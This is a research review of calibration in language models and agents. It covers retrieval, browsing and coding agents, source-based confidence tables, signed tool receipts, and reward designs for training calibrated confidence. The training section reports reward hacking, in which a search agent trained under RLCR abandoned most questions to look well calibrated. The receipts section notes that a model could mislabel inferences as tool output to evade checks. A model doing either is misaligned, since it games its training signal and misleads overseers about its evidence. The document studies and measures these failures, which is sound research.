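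On the two benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues plot average confidence, adding contradictory passages to the correct one lowered accuracy but left confidence about the same. Related and irrelevant passages had a smaller effect, but they made the models more confident even though they contained nothing that helped answer the question. A second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, showed the same broad pattern. Its ECE rose from 0.108 with the correct passage alone to between 0.462 and 0.509 with two contradictory ones.

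One of their examples asked for the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*, and the three passages named three different planets. The model noticed the conflict, chose one of the wrong planets and stated 80% confidence. Capping confidence in retrieved evidence at 85% would not have changed that number, but a learned calibrator could have used the disagreement between the passages to lower it well below 80%. The case is harder when all three passages agree on the same wrong answer, because nothing in the text reveals the error and the model can check it only against its own memory. A cap would at least limit the model's stated confidence.

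Few real searches return two invented passages for every correct one, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often real searches mislead a model. Synthetic passages may also be easier to handle in some ways. With ordinary Wikipedia retrieval and step-by-step prompting, Llama's average ECE was 0.446 or 0.491, depending on the search method. Both values are worse than in any synthetic mixture without contradictory passages, and the reason is not clear from the experiment.

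### Remembering, reasoning and looking up

Calibration varies among answers from memory, as it does among answers from retrieval. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares models whose abilities were reduced in different ways, including by using smaller models, damaging part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short and storing its parameters less precisely. In another condition, the model was given evidence to reason from. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, depending on where their ability came from. Partial or out-of-date memory produced substantially more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence.

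That result is intuitive. A model has little basis for naming the chief executive of a company it has never come across, but it can easily recall a name it learned two years ago, and nothing in its memory records that the person has since left. Both answers would come from parametric memory and fall under the same limit, though the outdated one probably needs much lower confidence. A calibrator could use signs that an answer may be outdated, such as a question about a post that changes hands often.

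*Mirage of Mastery* reports that language models overestimate their reasoning ability because they infer from memorised solutions that they can reason through similar problems. When the researchers altered science and technology problems while keeping them logically coherent, the models' judgments of which problems were feasible became inconsistent in over 45% of cases. The effect was strongest in science and medicine, where problems and vocabulary are most standardised. A model's confidence in an answer that it seems to have inferred may therefore come from memorisation.

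Longer reasoning does not reliably correct this. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models had to name the labels without seeing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, and 35.7% with a reasoning budget of 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. At much larger budgets, its accuracy recovered only to about where it had started.

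Search changed the result far more. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Three educated people without climate expertise had averaged 36.2%, and a small classifier trained on other IPCC statements reached 53.7%. Search also reduced the tendency to overstate the experts' confidence, from 0.066 to 0.030 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from 0 to 3.

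Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits performance on such tasks more than reasoning does. But the IPCC prints the confidence labels directly after the statements in its public reports, so a search can return the answer itself as well as evidence for it. The task also measures whether a model can identify the experts' confidence, rather than whether it can judge the reliability of its own answers. The result is therefore good evidence that search can make answers much more accurate, but weak evidence about calibration.

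It still shows that a strict retrieval limit can do harm. If Gemini 2.5 Pro stated its answers with 0.95 confidence, a limit of 0.80 would make its Brier score worse, because its accuracy of 89.3% is closer to 95% than to 80%. The same limit would have helped every small model that Liu and colleagues tested with ordinary retrieval.

### Agents that browse and read files

Overconfidence is clearest in agents that search repeatedly before answering. BrowseComp, released in April 2025, tests models on facts that are hard to find on the web. Xuan and colleagues cite it as one of the search benchmarks on which agents with tools had higher calibration errors than models without tools.

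In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp and asked each for a confidence from 0 to 100 with its final answer. The models answered roughly a third of the questions correctly. When they stated a confidence between 90% and 94%, the better model was right only 53.33% of the time. Accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70% and more than twice the overall rate when it was above 95%.

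The agent's stated confidence levels were much too high, but their order was useful. Ou and colleagues had the agent start again whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, for up to ten attempts. For gpt-oss-120b, the best version of this method raised accuracy from 33.8% to 54.5% with an average of 3.87 attempts. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts reached 47.5%. A cap of 0.80 would bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but if the retry threshold were 0.95, no capped answer could reach it, and the agent would use all ten attempts on every question. The retry rule would therefore have to use the original number, stored alongside the capped one.

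Part of the overconfidence may come from the prompt, which told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. BrowseComp's questions are also designed to be unusually hard, so calibration errors are probably larger on them than in everyday searches.

Agents that inspect software have a similar problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed finished attempts at coding tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. They could read the files but not the test results. A GPT model's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for a Gemini model, and 61% and 27% for a Claude model. When the agents were asked to look for faults, the share of failed attempts that they rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. The agents read the exact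 file contents, so the errors came from what they inferred. A rule that classed their estimates as tool reads would give them the highest confidence limit.

Newer models are much more accurate, and not all of them are overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, quizzed models from several leading laboratories on charts and tables supplied as images. The gap below is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

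| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| xAI's Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

The six models read the same images and answered the same questions, so the source can't explain the differences between them. Four were underconfident on average, and a cap could only leave their confidence unchanged or make them more underconfident. Gemini was so overconfident that even a cap of 0.80 would help. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini stated almost the same average confidence but differed greatly in accuracy, so no single correction based only on confidence and source would suit both.

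Sánchez also tested agents that had to find the evidence before answering. The agents answered 41 invented finance and insurance questions, three times each, by searching documents with ordinary file tools. In one condition the folder held only the documents with the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Accuracy for models from six laboratories ranged from 82.9% to 89.4% without the irrelevant documents and from 67.5% to 80.5% with them.

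The number of linked look-ups mattered more. In the crowded folder, the agents correctly answered 91.7% to 100% of the questions that needed two look-ups, but 38.1% to 71.4% of those that needed five. Accuracy was also lower when an agent had used up its search budget and had to answer anyway. GPT-5.6-sol was right 87.8% of the time when it answered freely and 44.0% when its budget ran out, compared with 87.0% and 71.6% for Fable 5. Ordinary software can log the number of steps and an exhausted budget as easily as the source, and either would be a sensible input to a calibrator.

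Only seven of the questions needed five look-ups, and Sánchez reports that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader scored the answers. Still, the drop from two look-ups to five was large for every model and roughly matches the arithmetic of inference chains.

### Fixed limits and the spread within a class

The same question can also need a different confidence limit when only the search engine changes. Xuan and colleagues tested their trained 3-billion-parameter search agent on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. It got 34.8% right with an ECE of 0.610 when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and 76.2% right with an ECE of 0.213 when it used a commercial web search service. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence barely differed, at about 0.96 with Wikipedia and 0.97 with web search.

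A limit of about 0.76, fitted to the web service, would remove the average gap there and cut the squared gap on the Wikipedia copy by more than half, from 0.37 to 0.17. A limit of 0.35, fitted to the Wikipedia copy, would raise the squared gap on the web service from about 0.05 to 0.17. When a model is overconfident with every version of a source, a designer who must choose a single limit does better to fit it to the most reliable version. Confidence will still be too high for the less reliable versions, but the average gap won't grow for any of them.

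Calibration varies just as much with code tools. After training to use code, but before any calibration training, the same small model had an ECE of about 0.69 on the AIME problems and 0.15 on MATH-500. The ECE for search on Natural Questions was between these, at 0.53, so code looks better calibrated than search if the comparison uses MATH-500 and worse if it uses AIME. The interpreter ran the programs as written in both cases, but the model had more chances to write the wrong program on the harder AIME problems.

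None of these experiments was designed to set confidence caps for types of source. Most compare whole set-ups, such as the same model with and without search, and score the final answer. But a model with a search tool may still answer from memory or mix sources in one answer. Setting a cap requires knowing how reliable claims based on a source are, and these averages only show what happens when the source is available.

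A more direct test would give one current model the same questions with each source in turn, label the basis of every claim, and compare accuracy at equal stated confidence. Repeating the test with other questions and another search engine would show whether the sources still rank in the same order. The best evidence so far comes from small models answering short factual questions. It supports at most a loose cap on stated confidence for a particular model and tool, revised whenever either changes, and does not support a single table of limits for all assistants.

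## Systems that set confidence by rule from the source

Some designers have built tables that set a model's stated confidence by the source of its evidence, and one has been tested directly. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) wrapped a small language model in ordinary software. The model supplies the answer, and the software picks how firmly to word it from a table of source classes and confidence bands.

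The software labels a claim by its source: the model's memory, a small document store, a derivation rule or a statement by the user. It makes two estimates of confidence in the claim and uses the lower, so one inflated estimate can't produce a confident answer. The first is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For the second, the model answers the question eight more times with some randomness, and the software counts how many of those answers match the original.

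The assistant can decline, give a doubtful hedge, give a confident hedge or plainly assert the answer. For scoring, Cochinescu assigns the two hedges and the assertion confidence levels of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The bottom row of the table shows, for comparison, a version that ignores the source.

| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric memory | Decline | Doubtful hedge | Assert |
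| Retrieval | Doubtful hedge | Confident hedge | Assert |
| Inference | Decline | Doubtful hedge | Confident hedge |
| User statement | Doubtful hedge | Confident hedge | Confident hedge |
| Source ignored | Doubtful hedge | Confident hedge | Assert |

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Kenya. The model answers "Nairobi" with an average token probability of 0.92, and seven of eight repeat answers agree (0.875). The assistant uses the lower figure, which is in the top band, so it asserts the answer. If only five of the eight had agreed (0.625), it would give a doubtful hedge, or a confident hedge if the same answer had come from the document store at that confidence. If only three had agreed (0.375), it would decline to answer from memory.

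The user then asks which continent Kenya is in. The software looks up Nairobi in a list of capitals and continents and finds Africa. Even if this inference keeps the full 0.875, the assistant can only say something like "I believe it's in Africa", because the table never allows it to assert an inference.

Only the row for user statements is strictly a cap, because it changes nothing below its limit. Compared with the version that ignores the source, the inference row lowers the wording by one step at every confidence level. The memory row does the same except in the top band, and the retrieval row leaves the wording unchanged. Cochinescu set all of these entries by judgment before building the system.

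### What the table changed

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the capitals of 60 countries. The model knew 45 of the capitals. Cochinescu generated 120 conversations of 24 turns each, in which a simulated user asked questions, repeated some of them later, made statements and offered corrections. Half of the statements and corrections were false. The document store covered 34 of the 60 countries, and one of its entries was out of date.

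Several versions of the software were tested on the same conversations. The rate of confidently asserted falsehoods was 8.7% when the assistant asserted everything, 3.05% with the confidence bands but no source classes, and 1.82% with both. The bands therefore account for about four-fifths of the improvement. Source classes contributed 1.2 percentage points, less than the 2 points Cochinescu had set in advance as the smallest difference worth having.

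Some of the improvement came from answering less often. The full system answered 83.3% of questions and got 92.4% of those right, while the version that asserted everything answered 92.5% and got 90.6% of those right. On those figures, the version that asserted everything correctly answered roughly three in four of the extra questions that the full system declined.

The clearest problem for the table is the 660 confident hedges, 609 for inferences and 51 for user statements, of which 96.8% were right. Treating such claims as 0.6 rather than 0.9 would help only if their accuracy were below the midpoint, 75%. The full system's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.25 and 0.27, compared with 0.0025 to 0.035 for the version that asserted everything.

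Cochinescu attributes much of that contrast to a coincidence. About 90% of the claims were right and plain assertion counts as 0.9, so asserting everything looked almost perfectly calibrated. That is a fair objection to the ECE figures, and "I believe" need not mean 60%. But whatever numbers the words stand for, plain assertions should be right more often than confident hedges, and with two of the confidence measures they were right less often. When the software used only the agreement among repeat answers as its confidence, 97% of the confident hedges were right, compared with 95% of the plain assertions. With token probability alone, the figures were 96% and 80%.

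After seeing the ECE results, Cochinescu added AUROC as a second test. AUROC was 0.653 for the full system and 0.715 for a simpler version that used only confidence thresholds. The source rules showed no sign of improving the ranking, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.598 to 0.718 and 0.681 to 0.755), so the experiment doesn't establish that they made it worse.

The source rules did the most damage when the confidence signal was poor. With token probability alone, AUROC was 0.569 under the simple thresholds and 0.410 under the full table. The small model sometimes gave fluent wrong answers, including a former capital at an average probability of 0.94. Cochinescu suggests that the table allowed errors like this to be asserted while holding accurate inferences to a lower confidence.

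### What 60 facts and a small model can settle

The 120 conversations provide far less evidence than 120 independent ones would, because they all draw on the same 60 facts and the software stored the model's answer to each fact and reused it. Cochinescu's narrower intervals come from resampling whole conversations. When he resampled facts instead, the interval for the best-performing version of the full table, which had an AUROC of 0.661, widened to between 0.452 and 0.885, a range that includes both chance and very good discrimination. New conversations about the same countries gave a similar score, 0.677, but could not fix the shortage of facts.

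Random variation between runs is another reason for caution about the 1.2-point gain. Each version drew its own random samples from the document store. This sampling alone caused different outputs on 239 of 1,869 questions between two versions that differed only in whether the assistant admitted its corrections aloud.

The inferences were also unusually safe. Each took one step through a reliable list, and a model that confused one African capital with another would still have named the right continent. The same row of the table might suit riskier inferences much better, such as a diagnosis from five symptoms. The retrieval row was hardly tested either, because every retrieved claim had a confidence of 0.80 and the assistant asserted them all.

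Before the main experiment, Cochinescu ran the software on a simulated model with errors planted in its knowledge. Source classes cut confident falsehoods from 14.1% to 9.4% in the simulation, a larger reduction than in the real model. The value of a fixed table appears to depend on which sources produce the errors, and in the simulation the designer had chosen those sources.

The experiment shows that a careful designer can write a sensible-looking table in advance and still put the most accurate category of claims in the wrong place. The software itself runs quickly, taking a median of 0.08 milliseconds per conversation. Most of the computation goes into the repeat answers, since each new fact needs eight extra calls to the model. It remains unknown whether a current large model would gain or lose from the same table.

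By contrast, the software used more than the source class to judge user corrections. It accepted a correction to a stored belief if its confidence in that belief was below 0.75 or if the document store supported the correction. It accepted 12 of 27 true corrections to stored beliefs and 19 of 131 false ones. The true and false corrections came from the same user and belonged to the same source class. The difference in acceptance rates came mostly from checking the documents, so its size depends on how complete and up to date those documents are.

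### Confidence computed from checked evidence

A rule can also use the amount of evidence behind an answer to set confidence. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions about films. R2C2 is a shared task in which research teams' systems answer the same questions and give a confidence with each answer. Every answer comes from a fixed collection of documents, so a table of source classes would put them all under retrieval.

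The team's language model, Qwen3.5-122B, searched about two million passages. A separate program controlled what it could submit:

1. The model records a claim and quotes the passage that supports it.
2. The program checks that the quotation appears in the passage, and two smaller models check that it supports the claim.
3. The model submits an answer. The program accepts it only if verified claims from two passages stand behind it, or one very strongly supported claim, and if the computed confidence is high enough.
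4. The program calculates the confidence from the verified claims, giving more weight to those that share words with the answer. The model has no way to state a confidence of its own.

The system ran each question three or four times. It hid the passages from earlier runs so that each new run had to find different ones.

The task scores confidence with the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR). One reward is the average confidence on right answers, and the other is 1 minus the average confidence on wrong answers. The harmonic mean is high only if both are high. The team's best official run averaged 85% confidence on its right answers and 65% on its wrong ones, so its rewards were 0.848 and 0.346 and its HMR was 0.49. The run ranked 6th of 25 for accuracy, with 59 of 64 questions right, but 13th for HMR.

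HMR can be misleading. A system that stated 50% for every answer would score 0.50, slightly above this run. Knafou and colleagues point out that a system that got everything wrong and always stated 0% would score a perfect 1. Six of the twelve runs that scored above theirs got fewer than 70% of the questions right. When accuracy is high, the score also depends on very few errors. If the best run had stated 0% instead of 100% on just one of its five wrong answers, its HMR would have risen from 0.49 to 0.66.

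Confidence based on the evidence count had an AUROC of 0.463 for a single pass, slightly worse than chance, and 12 of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50% were right. This confidence measured how much supporting text the model had collected, which was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right.

The system could give a wrong answer even when its evidence was accurate. Asked what food the film character Hannibal Lecter is associated with, it answered "fava beans" with 100% confidence. The expected answer was liver with Chianti. The system had quoted the full line, which names liver, fava beans and Chianti, but copied the wrong part into its answer. On four questions that asked for a number, different passes gave different totals, such as 8 and 18. Every claim behind these totals was true, but the evidence check did not test whether the list of claims was complete. For each question,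 one pass had found the right number, but the system chose a different one.

The model was still overconfident on its errors when it rated the answers itself. In a run that the team never submitted, the same model reviewed the evidence from all the passes, chose an answer and stated its own confidence. It got 60 of the 64 questions right, but its stated confidence averaged 82.5% on the four it got wrong. The program's best official run gave 65% on its errors, so the outside calculation was less overconfident than the model on these few cases.

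The length of the model's longest stretch of reasoning in a single pass separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.707, with longer reasoning taken to mean lower confidence. The number of searches (0.559) and the number of tool calls (0.586) did worse. Knafou and colleagues turned reasoning length into a rule that set stated confidence to 100% if the longest stretch was shorter than the median and to 0% otherwise. This raised the single-pass HMR from 0.27 to 0.66.

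The rule would nevertheless be a poor guide for a reader. It gave 0% confidence to 26 of the 58 right answers, and its Brier score is 0.42, whereas stating 90% for every answer would have scored a better 0.085. The extreme rule does well on HMR because both of HMR's averages are linear in stated confidence. Unlike the Brier score, HMR therefore doesn't reward stating 80% when an answer has an 80% chance of being right.

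Agreement between separate passes is probably the more useful signal. A second rule set confidence at 100% if at least two passes reached the answer independently, 50% if several passes proposed answers without such agreement, and 0% if only one pass proposed anything. With this rule, the system got 60 questions right and HMR rose to 0.70, but running four passes takes about four times as much computation as running one. The team devised both rules after studying errors on the same 64 questions they used for scoring, so the results may well overstate how well the rules work. Knafou and colleagues recommend fitting a statistical model to these signals on other questions, which would make the confidence learned.

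### Proving that a tool returned a value

A model that labels its own claims may report a search it never made or present a guess as a tool's output. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system, NabaOS, that guards against this by keeping a record outside the model of every tool call.

When the model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and creates a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't see, so the model can't forge receipts. In its reply, the model tags each claim with a source class and the receipt that supports it, and the software compares the two.

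If an assistant says that Alice sent five emails and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch. It treats "Alice seems worried about the deadline" as an inference and checks only that her emails exist. A claim that a search found nothing must match an empty result. Basu takes these classes of claim from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes ways of knowing such as perception, inference and testimony. He ranks the classes by how much confidence they deserve, with direct tool output highest and claims without evidence lowest, but sets no numerical limits.

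Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, and it raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios. It did worst on sources the assistant had never opened, catching 78.4%. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, although the six kinds of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. Both figures are well above the 68% achieved by the best alternative he tried, a classifier trained on features of the response.

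Claims in responses that the system marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those it marked "ungrounded". These figures come from a test with planted errors, which is a reason not to use them as caps for tool reads and memory. Basu also describes the ungrounded group as opinions with no known right answer, so the 71.2% accuracy is hard to interpret.

A valid receipt proves only that the tool returned the value. Most errors among fully verified claims came from tools that returned wrong data, and Basu says the system cannot detect such failures. If an assistant passed 3,000 feet instead of 3,000 metres to the boiling-point program, it would get a valid receipt for 97 °C, and its report would match the receipt.

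The labels also depend partly on the model tagging its responses correctly. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the required tags, and the software treated the rest as ungrounded. A model that tagged every inference as tool output could evade some of the checks, but the software would still detect an invented tool call.

### Evidence that does not support the claim

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers record what AI agents do, and distinguishes what influenced an answer from what supports it. For example, a tool's output or a false note in memory can influence an agent's decision without justifying it.

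*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard record that links each claim in an answer to its evidence. The record stores the system's declared confidence, a separate "grounded" confidence calculated from the evidence, and the gap between them. If the system can't measure something, the record must give the reason, not a zero.

One version of the standard turns the measurements into labels through a fixed sequence of rules. A claim with almost no evidence is "speculative". If it has some evidence but the sources conflict, it is "contested", and if the evidence is old, it is "outdated". Only a claim that avoids all three can become "stable" or "probable". A retrieved claim could receive any of these labels. But the rules work only if the scores behind them are sound, and several of the tests that Ozturk and Aydiner report went badly. Both work for the company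 that develops the system they tested, so their openness about the failures is welcome.

One score measured support by counting shared words. On a set of 105 constructed examples, it averaged 0.780 for claims that the source supported and 0.890 for claims that it contradicted, because a claim can contradict a source while sharing most of its words. For example, "Water boils at 70 °C at 3,000 metres" shares nearly every word with a page that gives 90 °C. The score should also have been higher for claims that the source did not address than for claims that it contradicted, but it was higher in fewer than 1% of the pairs.

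A detector that looked for changed numbers, dates, names and negations did much better on constructed examples, catching 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagging 3 of 26 supported claims. On answers from a live system, the main version flagged only 33 of 59 answers that contained invented material, and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones. Lowering confidence whenever the detector flagged an answer would have penalised about a third of the clean answers and missed nearly half of those with invented material.

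Evidence can also be lost before it reaches the model. In a test by Ozturk and Aydiner with 250 questions, the search step selected a passage containing the answer for 221. The software then cut the text to fit the model's input, and in 118 of those cases it cut out the answer. A search log would record successful retrieval in all 221 cases, although in more than half of them the model would have had to guess or rely on memory. A rule based on that log would wrongly give those answers the confidence limit for retrieved evidence. After a repair, the software kept the relevant text in all 221 cases. They checked only whether the text was present, so the test doesn't show whether the repair improved the answers.

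A model can also read a supporting page and still answer from memory. Ozturk and Aydiner cite Wallat and colleagues, who found that up to 57% of citations in the systems they studied did not reflect what the model had relied on. One way to test reliance is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. In a small trial of this kind, all five answers followed the altered value. This suggests that the system used the source, but it also means that a wrong value in the source would have produced five wrong answers.

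In one record from the live system, the digital signature passed its check, but three other checks failed and two could not run. Even a record that passed every check would show only that nobody had altered the account of how the system reached its answer, and the answer could still be wrong.

### Grading each step by its past errors

To estimate how likely a claim is to be true from its source, a system needs to know how often that source has been right. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, borrows a method for this from hadith scholarship, the study of reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Hadith scholars recorded the chain of people who passed on each report and judged how reliable each person was. Raja does the same for the websites, text extractors and language models that pass a claim along.

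Each narrator has a grade for each subject, from reliable to rejected, and audits can raise or lower it. A chain normally takes the grade of its weakest narrator. If the record of a step is missing, the whole chain counts as weak. Independent chains that agree can raise a grade. The system also compares the claim with what it already holds. The chain's grade and the result of this comparison determine whether the system serves the claim, sends it to a human reviewer or withholds it.

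In one of Raja's examples, a system takes the formula for a photon's momentum from a physics textbook. The book and the text extractor have good grades, but the language model that processed the text is a new version with no grade yet, so the chain falls into the second tier. The system also finds a page with a different formula for momentum and sends the claim to a reviewer, who recognises that one formula applies to photons and the other to everyday objects.

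Grades like these still cap confidence, but they are based on errors found in audits. Raja tested the method on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks by planting errors at known rates. Two text extractors corrupted 1% and 18% of the claims that passed through them, and two language-model steps corrupted 2% and 15%. The system had to infer the grades from a sample of audited claims.

It graded three of the four correctly and rejected the step with the 15% error rate almost everywhere. It never graded the extractor with the highest error rate, 18%. Raja explains that this extractor appeared too rarely in the audited sample. That is hard to reconcile with the design, which assigned extractors to claims uniformly at random. An ungraded source is not necessarily safe, and splitting grades by subject leaves less evidence for each grade.

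The system withheld all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected step, or 29% of the claims in the test. Most of them were probably intact. If the rejected step was the one with a 15% error rate, the planted error rates imply that 70% to 84% were, depending on the extractor. Rejecting a whole source because of a 15% error rate is a severe policy. Raja's grades clearly show which step caused each rejection.

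None of the claims the system served contained a planted error, but in the main comparison it served only 4.8% of all claims. The component that checked claims against existing knowledge could not reach a verdict on most ordinary text, so the system sent nearly all claims to review or left them unserved. Raja planned to compare the system with one that used confidence scores, at equal coverage, but could not raise the first system's coverage far enough. The scores were also unsuitable because they could not reflect the planted errors. They were calculated from surface features of the text before the errors were added. A fair comparison between graded sources and a model's real confidence in its own claims still has to be made.

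## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model answers questions with known solutions, and an algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average and declining to answer earns 0, so training encourages guessing. As the MIT researcher Mehul Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure". The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds, so a right guess earns the same at 99% confidence as at 30%.

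In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

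The model had become more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). It stated 85% to 100% confidence in almost every answer. On CommonsenseQA, the same high confidence looked well calibrated because about 90% of the model's answers were right.

### Adding the squared error to the reward

Damani and colleagues' alternative, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared confidence error from the reward for correctness:

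reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the answer has a chance *a* of being right, the average reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)² − *a*(1 − *a*) = *a*² − (*q* − *a*)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true chance *a* that its answer is right, which gives it an average reward of *a*². It also does best to give the answer most likely to be right, since an answer with a 60% chance gets 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated but gets no reward.

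The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score's heavy penalty for confident errors supports caps, but it also makes the score risky to use in training. If it replaces the squared error, a model that truthfully states its chance *a* of being right gets an average reward of *a* + *a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*). This is negative unless *a* is above about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which scores zero, beats an honest guess with a 50% chance of being right. In a toy game of predicting random draws, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the squared error got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA the logarithmic version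 did not collapse, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than RLCR.

The table compares RLCR with two calibrators that Damani and colleagues fitted to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. One was a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an answer was right. The other was a linear probe on the first model's internal activations.

| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
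|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly (62.1% against 63.0%). The second model came close to RLCR on the training questions, but RLCR ranked answers much better on the six other question sets. Those sets supplied no paragraphs to read, so the model had to answer from memory or by reasoning. With both the questions and the source of evidence changed, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That is still far better than ordinary training, but too high for a reader to take the stated confidences literally. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR also sometimes gave incompatible answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

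The comparison was closer for mathematics. After training on maths problems, RLCR and the second model both had an ECE of 0.10 on similar problems, but the second model's confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR was again somewhat better on other subjects.

RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states a confidence. The analysis improves calibration, but the reward matters more. Removing the analysis raised the HotpotQA ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

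### Search agents that learn to fail safely

Under RLCR, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study compared search with code, suspected that this overlap in rewards would cause trouble for agents that use tools. They trained three small models to search a copy of Wikipedia under several reward functions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions.

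| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with one third of the confidence penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR gave by far the best calibration but roughly halved the accuracy. Its figures, including a Brier score of 0.091, are what one would get if the agent stated 100% confidence on all its right answers and on wrong answers to 9.1% of the questions, and 0% on the remaining 68.6%. On that reading, the low ECE came from the two thirds of questions the agent gave up on, and it was still overconfident on the rest, where it stated 100% confidence but was right 71% of the time.

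Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. Any answer with a real chance of being right earns more than zero, so the formula does not favour giving up, but it gives very little incentive to find a better answer on hard questions. For a model that states its true chance of being right, improving that chance from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the average reward, compared with 0.05 under the right-or-wrong reward. Improving it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. This probably helps explain why the effect on accuracy varied. Under RLCR, the 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, which was harder for it.

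A smaller confidence penalty solves much of the problem. With a third of the penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns two thirds of a point and a wrong one still earns nothing. The margin-separated reward also guarantees a gap:

- A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²).
- A wrong answer earns −β₂*q*².

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive. A right answer therefore earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. But this reward doesn't always favour truthful confidence. If the answer has a chance *a* of being right, the average reward is highest at

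*q* = β₁*a* / (β₁*a* + β₂(1 − *a*)).

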